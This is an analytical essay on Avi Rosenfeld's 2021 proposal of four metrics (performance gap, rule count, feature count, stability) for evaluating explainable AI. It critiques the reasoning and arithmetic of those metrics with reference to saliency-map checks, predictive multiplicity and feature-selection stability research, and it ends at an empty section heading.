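# Avi Rosenfeld's "Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence" (AAMAS 2021)

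## The paper and its case against relying on user studies

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) covers methods that explain to people how an AI system reaches its outputs. Demand for these methods comes from models whose internal logic people cannot readily follow, which researchers call black boxes. A large neural network, for example, uses so many numerical weights that a doctor who inspected every one would still not know why it flagged one scan and passed another. Over the past decade, researchers have devised many ways of explaining black boxes, but they have had more trouble deciding which explanations are good. They usually test explanations with a user study, an experiment that measures how explanations affect people's performance, understanding, trust or satisfaction.

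*Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a six-page paper by Avi Rosenfeld of the Jerusalem College of Technology, argues that user studies alone are not enough to evaluate explainable AI. Rosenfeld wants researchers to measure the explanation itself, and he proposes four metrics: D, the difference in performance between a black box and a transparent alternative; R, the number of rules in the explanation; F, the number of features (input variables) used to generate it; and S, its stability when the data change slightly.

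The paper appeared in the Blue Sky track of AAMAS, the main international conference on autonomous agents, which met online in May 2021. AAMAS's *Blue Sky Ideas Track* page says the track is for risky and provocative ideas, free of the "result-oriented standards" of the main programme. The track allowed four pages plus references. Rosenfeld accordingly reports no experiment and computes none of his metrics on a real system, and his figures are illustrations.

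The college's *Faculty Research Profile* lists medical data analysis, robot coordination and human-computer interaction among Rosenfeld's subjects. (Ariel Rosenfeld of Bar-Ilan University, whose papers appear in the same bibliography, is a different person.) In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) organised the field around five questions: why a system needs an explanation, who receives it, what form it can take, when it should appear and how to evaluate it. They found that engineers had standard measures of a model's accuracy and researchers had standard questionnaires for a user's workload, but nobody had an accepted measure for the explanations that systems give users. They mentioned counting rules or features as one possible measure, and the 2021 paper builds on that suggestion.

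### Three ways of producing an explanation

The simplest way to explain a model is to use one that people can read directly, because the model is then its own explanation. Sehgal, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Creates a Simple Endoscopic Classification System that Improves Dysplasia Detection*, built such a model for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can turn into cancer. Three expert endoscopists assessed videos from 40 patients, and an algorithm condensed their assessments into a decision tree with two questions, short enough for a student to memorise. The tree classes tissue as dysplastic, meaning precancerous, if it has nodules or ulcers, or if it is flat but has an abnormal surface pattern. Otherwise, it classes the tissue as not dysplastic. The tree was right 92% of the time, more often than any of the three experts. The team then taught it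 to 13 trainee specialists and nine medical students, and their average accuracy rose from 60% to 66%.

Feature selection explains less but leaves more freedom in the choice of model. The analyst narrows the inputs to the few that matter and shows people those. *Development and validation of a risk prediction model to diagnose Barrett's oesophagus* (2020), on which Rosenfeld was first author, started with questionnaires from 1,299 patients and used two statistical filters to find the answers that carried independent information about the diagnosis. According to the review *Screening for Barrett's Oesophagus*, the finished model uses eight, including age, sex, smoking and waist circumference. A doctor who knows these eight inputs knows what the prediction is based on, even without understanding how the model combines them.

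Post-hoc explanations come from a separate method applied after the fact. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to read scans. An engineer runs thousands of cases through the network, records the outputs, and trains a small decision tree to reproduce them. The doctor sees the tree, but the network still makes the decisions. The tree is a surrogate, which Rosenfeld calls a "proxy model." Other post-hoc methods include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the network, and LIME, a popular program that alters the inputs and records how the output changes.

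Fidelity, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's own logic, is especially important when the explanation is post hoc. In 2019 Rosenfeld and Richardson distinguished fidelity, which they called faithfulness, from explicitness, or how easily the intended user can understand the explanation. They called a model transparent only if its explanation had both. In 2021 Rosenfeld uses "transparency" and "fidelity" as synonyms, but the older distinction matters for his evidence.

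### The cancer-imaging scenario

Rosenfeld imagines a company, XYZ, with an AI agent that reads medical images for signs of cancer. Radiologists find 97% of cancers and the agent finds 99.5%, but they miss different ones, so together they could in principle find them all. However, the agent gives no explanation, and the company has noticed that its users often trust the agent when they should not.

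If radiologists miss 30 of 1,000 cancers and the agent misses a different five, they disagree on 35 cases, and the agent is right in 30 of them. A radiologist who always defers to the agent finds 995. It is hard for an explanation to help her find the last five as well, because she has to pick them out of the 35 disagreements without losing any of the other 30. An explanation that only makes her more confident in the agent can't improve on always deferring to it.

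Besides accuracy, XYZ wants to know whether radiologists would learn to find cancer better if the agent explained itself, which of several candidate explanations is best and by what measure, and whether the agent is safe. It also wants to know how it would detect and quantify the problem if the agent's errors fell on the patients of one ethnic minority, and who would be liable.

Rosenfeld thinks these questions call for two kinds of test. For legal, ethical and safety purposes, and usually for scientific discovery, he wants a yes-or-no verdict. An auditor who uses a surrogate to show that the agent treats ethnic groups alike has shown this only for the surrogate. The agent may be biased in exactly the cases where the two differ, even if there are few of them, so a high score for the explanation doesn't rule out bias. For trust and joint performance he wants a graded test, because a partly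 faithful explanation may still be useful. For example, if a black box finds more cancers than any transparent model, some loss of transparency can be acceptable.

The 2019 paper contains an earlier attempt to put both kinds of test into one formula. Rosenfeld and Richardson gave each goal of a system a grade between 0 and 1 and an importance weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and multiplied everything together:

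Utility = (weight₁ × grade₁) × (weight₂ × grade₂) × …

A zero on any goal makes the whole product zero, as it should for a hard requirement such as legal fairness. The product handles graded goals less well. When a designer compares two systems on the same goals, the weights multiply both totals by the same factor, so giving accuracy more weight than clarity never changes which system scores higher. The 2021 paper drops the product and instead subtracts penalties from a model's performance.

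### The objections to user studies

Rosenfeld accepts that researchers can use user studies to evaluate explanations for graded purposes, but he argues that a good result may mean little. He starts with user satisfaction, since people can be happy with an explanation that has little to do with the model.

His example is the saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image-recognition networks with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. In a separate test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A map that reflects what a network has learned should look very different after either treatment. Two of the methods, Gradients and GradCAM, passed. Two others, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, failed because they produced nearly the same maps from a scrambled network as from a working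 one. Rosenfeld loosely summarises this as maps often being the same whatever the input. The maps do depend on the input image, and some resemble the output of a simple edge detector, but some don't reflect the model. This finding supports his argument better than his own wording does, since a map that traces the outline of a bird looks convincing to anyone who sees the bird.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged answers from large language models with the help of various explanations, including the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it produces on the way to an answer. Users who found a trace or its summary helpful tended to conclude that the answer was correct, and the more convincing the explanations were, the worse users became at catching wrong answers. One format did better, as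 users mostly rated it helpful and those who did had the highest accuracy and the lowest rate of misplaced trust. A satisfaction survey would have missed the harm from the other formats, which the researchers found because they also counted how often users accepted wrong answers. The problem is therefore what many user studies measure, more than the practice of studying users.

Rosenfeld also suspects confirmation bias, in that researchers may build a study so that it confirms the worth of their own method. His only citation for this is *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which discusses bias in the person making a decision, such as a novice doctor who settles on a diagnosis and then looks for findings that fit it. Wang, Yang and colleagues designed a diagnostic tool with 14 hospital clinicians, most of whom deliberately avoided looking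 at the system's prediction first. The one who did start from it, after seeing the system succeed on an earlier patient, made a mistake on the next. The study doesn't examine how researchers design experiments, so Rosenfeld's claim about them is his own argument, with no finding to support it.

Rosenfeld could have found better support in a paper he uses for another purpose, Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin complains that researchers tend to demonstrate saliency maps only for the correct label. She prints the maps for a picture of a dog twice, once as evidence for "Siberian husky" and once as evidence for "transverse flute", and the two look essentially the same. A demonstration that shows only the husky map is arranged, perhaps innocently, so that it can only succeed, and it reassures readers about both the method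 and the network.

The most searching objection also comes from Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. If the explanation follows a different logic from the black box, it is unclear what the user study is testing. If it follows the same logic, the explanation could be used on its own and the black box discarded. She reasons that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it redundant, so any explanation that people still need must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when. Even when a surrogate's outputs match the model's, it may reach them in a different way. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a surrogate could match most of the model's predictions with a rule about race,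 which the model never uses. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it built a linear approximation of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

The dilemma is hard to escape when explanations serve legal or safety purposes, which is where Rosenfeld applies it. He calls user studies of low-fidelity explanations "inherently flawed" when they aim to validate such concerns. The dilemma is weaker when the goal is joint performance. A study of XYZ's radiologists would test whether they find more cancers with the explanation than without it, and the result would be meaningful even if the explanation were only a rough guide to where the agent tends to fail. A faithful explanation also doesn't have to stand in for the whole model, although the other half of the dilemma assumes it does, as does Rudin's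 definition. For example, a true statement that the agent ignores a patient's age is faithful and useful, but nobody could diagnose cancer with it. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosenfeld grants that post-hoc explanations help people understand black boxes.

### What 3,800 people did with a transparent model

Rosenfeld relies on one large study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), as evidence that better explanations may not help. The researchers ran four online experiments, with 1,250, 750, 1,000 and 800 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw its coefficients, the dollar amounts it adds for each bathroom or square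 foot, and others saw only its prediction. The researchers chose the models and apartments so that the presentation varied across the groups while nearly all the predictions stayed the same.

In the first experiment, each participant guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price. As the researchers had expected, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. They also reported slightly more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely than others followed the opaque eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, most would have done better by copying the model.

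The first experiment included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the coefficients, and so the source of the error, corrected the price less than people who saw a black box. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model's prediction, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients did not appear. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned, but it essentially vanished among people who were warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people overlook the odd apartment because they are busy with the coefficients.

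Rosenfeld reports that more detailed explanations hurt performance and that some explanations damage users' understanding of an agent's decisions. The second claim holds only for the eight-feature model with visible coefficients, whose predictions people found hardest to guess. The two-feature version improved understanding, measured this way.

A larger difficulty is that the models in these experiments were linear regressions, so the coefficients on the screen were the model itself, not a surrogate, a saliency map or any other post-hoc explanation. The explanations were perfectly faithful, and people still missed the errors. Rosenfeld's preference for transparent models rests on the assumption that faithful explanations help. The study is evidence against that assumption at least as much as against user studies or post-hoc methods. It also makes relevant again the distinction he had set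 aside between faithfulness and explicitness, because eight coefficients can be entirely accurate and still too much to take in.

Rosenfeld's metrics would have given little warning of this. The two models were almost equally accurate, so D would have been close to zero. The two-feature model would have scored better on F, which was right for the guessing task, but the number of features seemed to make little difference to whether people noticed the model's mistakes. The participants were laypeople working with one simple model. Radiologists reading scans might behave differently, and only an experiment with them could settle that.

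It took a user study with safeguards against bias to find all this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had predicted in writing that people would follow the clear, simple model more closely, then reported that they did not. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that user studies merely confirm what their designers believe. They advise testing models on users and distrusting the designer's intuition. Rosenfeld does not really disagree. He says that his metrics can be used alone or alongside user studies, and he leaves several of the hardest choices to such studies: how much extra accuracy justifies a black box for a given purpose, and how heavily to penalise each additional rule or feature and unstable explanations.

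## Measuring the performance gap between a black box and its explanation

Designers usually accept a black box because they expect it to perform better than a model people can read. D, the first of Rosenfeld's four metrics, measures that advantage. The designer builds the best transparent model she can, tests both models on the same cases, and subtracts the transparent model's performance from the black box's. She then decides whether the difference justifies the loss of transparency.

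In the cancer-imaging scenario, the black box is 99.5% accurate. If a transparent model is 95.5% accurate, the gap is 0.04, or 40 scans in 1,000, and Rosenfeld writes that a quantity he calls δ must be below 0.04 to justify the black box. Here δ works as the smallest improvement in accuracy for which the designer would give up transparency. If a model that uses constructed features (quantities computed from the raw inputs) reaches 99%, the gap is five scans in 1,000, and δ must be below 0.005. A hospital that sets δ at 0.01 would therefore keep the black box in the first case and give it up in the second.

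A gap in percentage points doesn't show how many errors remain. In 1,000 cases, going from 95.5% to 99.5% accuracy removes 40 of 45 errors, while going from 60% to 64% removes 40 of 400, and D is 0.04 both times. The choice of performance measure matters even more. Suppose ten scans in 1,000 show cancer. A model with the single rule "no scan shows cancer" is perfectly transparent and 99% accurate, so D is only 0.005 when the black box is 99.5% accurate, yet the model misses every cancer. Rosenfeld allows for measures other than accuracy, and XYZ would need one that counts missed cancers separately from false alarms.

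### Two definitions of D and two uses of δ

Rosenfeld first defines D as the performance difference between the agent and the logic presented as its explanation. Later he defines it as the difference between the black box and the "best observed transparent model." These definitions can give different values because an engineer trains a surrogate on the agent's outputs, including its mistakes, but would normally train a transparent model on confirmed diagnoses. Suppose the black box is 99.5% accurate, the surrogate 94%, and the best transparent model 95.5%. D is then 0.055 under the first definition and 0.04 under the second. A hospital willing to give up at most 0.05 in accuracy for transparency would keep the black box under the first definition and drop it under the second.

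When choosing a model, it is right to compare the black box with the best transparent model, since a poor surrogate shouldn't count in the black box's favour. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, also read D as this comparison. But D then no longer measures the explanation. Every explanation of XYZ's agent gets the same D, however misleading it is, so D can't help the company choose among its candidates. Comparing the agent with the explanation's own logic would help, but only where the explanation makes predictions, as a surrogate does but a saliency map doesn't.

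The symbol δ also does two jobs. Rosenfeld introduces it as the measured change in performance between the two models. He then compares P_t, the performance of the transparent model, with P_b − δ, where P_b is the performance of the black box. If δ were the measured gap, this comparison would always end in a tie, because 0.995 − 0.04 is 0.955 by construction. The arithmetic works only if D is the measured gap and δ is a price that someone sets separately:

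D = P_b − P_t

Use the black box only if D > δ.

When Rosenfeld discusses legal, ethical and safety questions, he goes back to using δ in the other sense, as the measured gap, D. He writes that a δ above some trivial value ε shows that the explanation and the agent are not the same. He also writes that the two models are equivalent if δ is zero, which is wrong.

### Equal accuracy without agreement

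Suppose two models classify the same 1,000 scans as cancer or no cancer. Each is wrong on 50 scans, and they are never wrong on the same one. Both are 95% accurate, so D is zero, but they disagree on 100 scans.

The error rates set limits on how far two models can disagree. When there are only two possible answers, models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If one makes *a* errors, the other makes *b*, and they share *s* of them, they disagree on (*a* − *s*) + (*b* − *s*) cases. This number is lowest when the more accurate model's errors are all among the other's, which leaves the difference between *a* and *b*. It is highest when they share no errors, which gives the sum. In terms of error rates e₁ and e₂:

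|e₁ − e₂| ≤ disagreement ≤ min(1, e₁ + e₂)

The upper bound is capped because models can't disagree on more than 100% of cases. The lower bound is the size of D. Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, state the same bounds and also illustrate them with two models that are 95% accurate.

Rosenfeld's black box makes five errors per 1,000 scans and the transparent model, which is 95.5% accurate, makes 45, so they disagree on between 40 and 50 scans. If they disagree on 40, the black box is right every time, but if they disagree on 50, the transparent model is right on all five scans that the black box gets wrong. The performance gap D is 0.04 in both cases, although a radiologist would care a great deal about the difference between them.

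Two models this accurate can disagree on only a few cases, so treating them as equivalent because they are equally accurate does limited harm. At higher error rates, they can disagree on more. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, studied models that predict rearrest from the records of 5,380 people in the COMPAS data. The most accurate linear model misclassified 32.7% of them. Another linear model, with an error rate less than one percentage point higher, gave the opposite prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one linear model within a percentage point of the best gave a different prediction from the best model. These models differed even though all of them were readable, weighted sums of the same 18 features.

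Medical images give similar results. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each combination of four network designs and five kinds of image. Within each group of 50, only the random starting weights of the last layer differed. In statistical tests, only two of the 1,000 networks differed significantly in accuracy from the best network in their group. Yet the share of images on which not all 50 networks agreed ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound, so the diagnosis for those patients could depend on the random starting weights.

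This is usually called *predictive multiplicity*. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) connects it with a "crisis of justifiability", in which an applicant denied a loan by one model can point to an equally accurate model that would have approved it.

### Counting disagreements directly

Rosenfeld describes D as similar to the disagreement metric in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017). Lakkaraju and colleagues approximate a black box with a small set of if-then rules. For each rule, they count the cases that meet its conditions but get a different label from the black box, and disagreement is the sum of these counts. If a rule labels smokers over 50 as depressed, and the black box labels 30 of them healthy, the rule adds 30 to the total. They also report an agreement rate, the share of all cases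 on which the rules and the black box give the same label. On health records of about 33,000 people, their rules matched a five-layer neural network about 85% of the time with an average of ten conditions per rule. Competing methods needed at least 20 conditions to do as well.

Neither count uses the true diagnosis, so disagreement measures how well the rules imitate the black box, whereas D shows which model is right more often. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), which Rosenfeld cites, separates accuracy from fidelity for this reason. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) likewise lists performance difference and disagreement as separate measures, and warns that a single score per model obscures differences in behaviour.

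The bounds let us infer more about D from the disagreement rate than the reverse. If two models disagree on 2% of cases, D can't exceed 0.02, but models with a D of zero may still disagree on a share of cases up to twice their shared error rate. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about a black box from its surrogate therefore needs the disagreement rate, which she can compute on scans without a diagnosis. A designer choosing which model to deploy needs D, because disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong.

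### What a gap of zero justifies

Rosenfeld concludes that if the gap is zero, the models are equivalent and designers should use the more transparent one. A gap of zero doesn't make the models equivalent, but the recommendation still holds. If two models make equally many mistakes, and the mistakes are equally serious, people lose nothing on average by choosing the one they can read and check.

Rudin would make it a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. That is a strong argument for replacing COMPAS with the three rules. But the two may flag different people, so a judge who has read the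 three rules still doesn't know how COMPAS would treat the defendant in front of her.

A bias audit needs more than equal accuracy. Rosenfeld recommends close inspection of any cases where the explanation's logic differs from the agent's, in case they reveal a bias. The advice is sound, but he uses a gap above ε as the sign that the two differ, and a serious bias can leave the gap at zero. Suppose 100 of XYZ's 1,000 scans come from patients of an ethnic minority:

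| Patients | Scans | Black-box errors | Transparent-model errors | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 100 | 50 | 5 | −0.45 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 0 | 45 | 0.05 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The transparent model makes wrong predictions for 5% of the patients in each group. The black box makes wrong predictions for half the minority patients and nobody else, and an audit of the transparent model would not reveal this.

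The figures are invented, but real disagreements can also affect one group more than another. In data on rearrest for violent crime, Marx and colleagues found that models within one percentage point of the best gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians. An auditor therefore has to compare the explanation's outputs with the black box's case by case, and separately for each group. If she only wants to know whether the agent makes more errors for one group, she can count its errors directly. Even if the outputs agreed perfectly, she wouldn't know the agent's reasons, as Rudin's example of the surrogate with a rule about race showed.

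### How hard the designer looked

D also depends on how much effort has gone into the search for a model, because "best observed" means the best model built so far, and a better one may exist. Further searching can only raise P_t on a given set of cases, so a measured D is best read as an upper limit on the performance lost by requiring transparency.

Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep-learning model from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. Older tree-building methods choose one condition at a time and may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable models then helped the team find problems in the data, and after several rounds of corrections the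 most accurate models were sparse, which D measured at the start would not have shown.

Designers can't simply pick the best transparent method from a ranking either. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For classification, which XYZ's agent performs, they found no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would perform best. Methods that explicitly search for small models also took significantly longer to train. The datasets were tabular, and images are probably harder, since Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains there, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into deep networks without losing accuracy.

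On tabular data the gap is often modest. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate than interpretable ones, but by a limited margin. When the gap is this small, the result can depend on how hard someone searches for an accurate interpretable model, and a company that sells a black box has little reason to search hard. Rudin's milder proposal would make organisations that introduce black boxes also report the accuracy of interpretable methods. In effect, they would have to publish D, and critics could see which methods they had tried.

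A small gap may also be due to chance. If the black box makes five errors on 1,000 test scans, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. That range includes the 1% error rate of Rosenfeld's 99% model, so a test of this size can't establish that the 0.005 gap is real. A test of 10,000 scans with the same error rates could. Searching through many transparent models can also hide a real gap, because the best model's score may be partly due to chance. Lockfisch and colleagues found that networks with the best scores on one set of images often did worse on another. The designer should choose her transparent model on one set of cases and measure D on a fresh one.

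### What to record alongside D

Wachowiak and colleagues point out that researchers often call such metrics objective, although the choice of metric, its settings and its weight are very subjective. Anyone who reports D should at least state the performance measure, the number of cases, and whether they compared the black box with its surrogate or with a separately trained transparent model. They should also list the transparent methods they tried and the time spent on them. For an audit, they should add the disagreement rate and the results for each group.

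She should also say whether she tested the models alone or together with their users. Rosenfeld's examples for D use the accuracy of the model alone. His 95.5% model is less accurate than XYZ's radiologists, who reach 97%. But a radiologist who can see why the model is wrong might do better with it than with the black box.

Finally, she should record δ, who chose it and when, because a designer who has already measured a gap of 0.04 can justify the black box by setting δ to 0.039.

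## Counting rules and features and testing stability

D compares two models, while Rosenfeld's other three metrics, R (rules), F (features) and S (stability), describe the explanation. He expresses each of the three as a deduction from the model's performance, so a designer can weigh a simpler explanation against a more accurate model in the same units.

### The number of rules

For R, the designer counts the rules in the explanation, allows a certain number for free, and deducts a fixed amount for each of the rest:

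Penalty = λ × L, where L = max(size − c, 0)

Here size is the number of rules, c is the number allowed without penalty, and λ (lambda), the penalty weight, is the performance deducted for each rule above c. Rosenfeld sets c to 1 by default. If λ is 0.005, an explanation with five rules has four above c and loses 0.02. A designer who thinks her users can easily follow five rules can set c to 5, so the deduction starts at the sixth.

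The weight sets how much accuracy an extra rule must add to be worth having. At 0.005, the rule must correct more than five scans in 1,000. This threshold stays the same however long the list gets, which makes little sense for large models. A tree with 201 rules loses 1.0, the whole accuracy scale, and one with 401 loses twice as much, although a reader who gave up at rule 50 would understand both equally badly.

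The idea of λ comes from Rudin, who applies it while training a model. Her algorithm searches for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size

With λ at 0.01, the search adds a rule only if the rule cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. A search of this kind produced the three-rule list that performed about as well as COMPAS. Rosenfeld instead applies the penalty to a finished model and adds the penalty-free allowance. For models above the allowance, the two formulas give the same ranking given the same data and λ, because accuracy is one minus the error rate. But Rosenfeld's penalty doesn't shorten the model, as a penalty during training does, so a large deduction for R may mean only that nobody looked for a shorter one.

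Counting rules also ignores their length. Rudin describes a lender's model that denies a loan if the applicant has a short credit history and a bad past trade, or at least four bad past trades, or a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. This can be written as one rule or three, so with λ at 0.005 the penalty is either zero or 0.01. In *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) trained small trees to imitate black boxes and allowed at most 32 rules with at most five conditions each, which can still come to 160 conditions when every rule is written out in full.

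The lender's model can also cause the opposite problem. It might contain hundreds of such clauses, yet a rejected applicant needs to see only one that applied to her. Rosenfeld refers both to the rules in the agent's model and to the rules in the explanation, and here the two counts would be very different.

### The number of features

F uses the same formula, but size means the number of input features. Rosenfeld tentatively suggests an allowance of about seven for both R and F, based on George Miller's 1956 paper on how much information people can process at once, and says further studies are needed. Rudin also gives the limit as seven, plus or minus two, but one of the two papers she cites, by Nelson Cowan, has "the magical mystery four" in its title. With an allowance of four and a weight of 0.005, a seven-feature model would lose 0.015 instead of nothing. With an allowance of seven and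 the same weight, the eight-feature apartment model that people found hard to predict would lose only 0.005.

Counting raw inputs doesn't work for images, since a scan may have millions of pixels that nobody reads one by one. Rosenfeld therefore counts a constructed feature, such as an edge in a picture, as a single feature, provided the intended users understand it as well as they would a raw feature. Without this condition, XYZ could treat its network's output as a constructed feature and offer the explanation "report cancer if the network's score is above 0.5", which has one rule and one feature.

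Counting can't show whether users understand a feature. Ramon and colleagues faced this problem with black-box models that predict personal traits from thousands of Facebook "likes". They grouped the liked pages into broader categories, and rules based on these categories imitated the models better than rules about single pages. But they assumed that people would find the categories meaningful, because checking would have required experiments with people.

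### Why fewer should be better

Rosenfeld justifies the penalties with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and with Gigerenzer and Brighton's *Homo Heuristicus* (2009). He reads both as assuming that the world is orderly and that relatively simple rules can describe it. But Gigerenzer and Brighton reject this assumption, writing that the advantage of simplicity "is not because the world is similarly simple".

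Their main example is a rule of thumb called take-the-best. To guess which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate, it compares them on the most reliable cue, moves to the next cue only if the first doesn't separate them, and ignores everything after the first difference. Over 20 such studies, it consulted 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for multiple regression, and predicted more accurately. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this with a standard formula from statistics:

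Total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and what a method would predict on average over many samples of data. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. A flexible method can have little bias, but it also fits the accidents of each sample, which raises its variance. When Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to 30 days of London temperatures at a time, the most flexible curves fitted those days best, but a much simpler curve predicted other days better. Simple rules are likely to do well when data are scarce or noisy, even if the process behind the data is complicated.

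This is a good reason to try simple models, but not to penalise complex ones. If five rules predict better than 50, their accuracy on new cases already shows it, so penalising the larger set for its extra rules counts the same advantage twice. Rudin doesn't rely on Occam's razor either. She argues that a limited set of data usually allows many accurate models, and that at least one of them is probably simple. The better justification for R and F is that people can keep only a limited amount in mind, which varies with the people and the task.

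### Stability

S measures whether the explanation survives a small change in the data. Rosenfeld suggests bootstrapping, in which the designer draws cases at random from the original data, putting each one back before drawing the next, until she has a new set of the same size. Some cases then appear twice or more and others not at all. She generates the explanation again from the new set and compares it with the others by Jaccard similarity, the number of items two explanations share divided by the number of different items in both. If one explanation uses features A, B and C and another uses A, B and D, they share two of four, and the similarity is 0.5. The deduction is

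Penalty = λ × (1 − similarity)

so with λ at 0.05 this pair would cost 0.025.

Ramon and colleagues followed essentially this procedure. They drew ten bootstrap samples, extracted a set of rules from each, listed the features each set used, and averaged the Jaccard similarity over all 45 pairs. Comparing features is convenient but crude, because two trees that use the same features to reach opposite conclusions get the maximum score of 1. Rosenfeld also wants the changes to the data to be small, but an ordinary bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the cases.

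Jaccard similarity also tends to be higher for longer lists. Suppose a useless method picks features at random from a set of ten. If it picks two each time, the average similarity is about 0.14, but if it picks nine, the average is 0.82, because any two lists of nine must share at least eight features. The longer list therefore scores better on S, even though it scores worse on F.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, examined 15 published measures of stability, including Jaccard's, and found that none had all five properties they considered essential. Jaccard's lacked only the correction for chance. They proposed a measure that has all five. When every explanation uses *k* of the *d* available features, it amounts to averaging this quantity over all pairs:

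(shared features − *k*²/*d*) / (*k* − *k*²/*d*)

The term *k*²/*d* is the average overlap between randomly chosen lists. Random lists therefore score about 0, and identical lists score 1. If A, B, C and D are among ten available features, the pair above scores 0.52. If they are the only four features, the pair scores −0.33, because any two lists of three must then share at least two features, and these share only two. Jaccard similarity is 0.5 in both cases. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020), a study of microbiome data, adopted the corrected measure because of its five properties.

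Correlated features cause a different problem. Waist circumference and body weight carry much of the same information, so a method may choose waist in one sample and weight in the next. The lists {age, smoking, waist} and {age, smoking, weight} have a similarity of only 0.5, although they may lead to nearly the same predictions. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares measures that account for such substitutes. Across all 16,384 pairs of lists possible with seven features, their scores were very different from those of a measure that ignores substitutes.

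Another solution is to keep the correlated features together. Nogueira and colleagues tried this on artificial data with 100 features, of which 50 were relevant and strongly correlated. They used the elastic net, a form of regression that tends to give correlated features similar weights. Its stability was 0.34 when they tuned it only for predictive fit, and rose to 0.98 when they also tuned it for stability, with the same 14% error rate. But the stable version used around 50 features, so F would deduct about 0.215 with an allowance of seven features and a weight of 0.005.

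Rudin even counts instability as an advantage. If small changes in the data produce many different trees of equal accuracy, a doctor can choose the one that makes most sense to her. The tree no longer changes once the hospital adopts it, so S describes the method that produced the tree more than the tree itself. Instability matters more when researchers treat the chosen features as a discovery, because a gene selected in one sample but not in the next may have been selected by chance.

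### Shuffling the labels

An explanation can also be too stable. A program that names the same three features whatever the data scores a perfect 1 for stability. For this reason Rosenfeld mentions Adebayo and colleagues' data randomization test, in which the explanation should change when a network is trained on shuffled labels. Their networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than guessing on new images. They point out that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it explained nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses. With Guided BackProp, the map for a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit as relevant after the labels were shuffled.

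In this test, high similarity shows that the explanation doesn't depend on the data, but Rosenfeld writes that a lack of similarity shows this. The mistake matters for the score because a worthless explanation would receive no penalty if someone applied his formula, λ × (1 − similarity), to shuffled labels. The penalty here would have to be λ × similarity.

The result may also depend on how one measures similarity. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that some of the numerical measures showed a change where the maps looked much the same to the eye. The choice of images also matters in the companion test, which scrambles a network's weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided BackProp passed a version of this test that used specially constructed images.

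### A combined score

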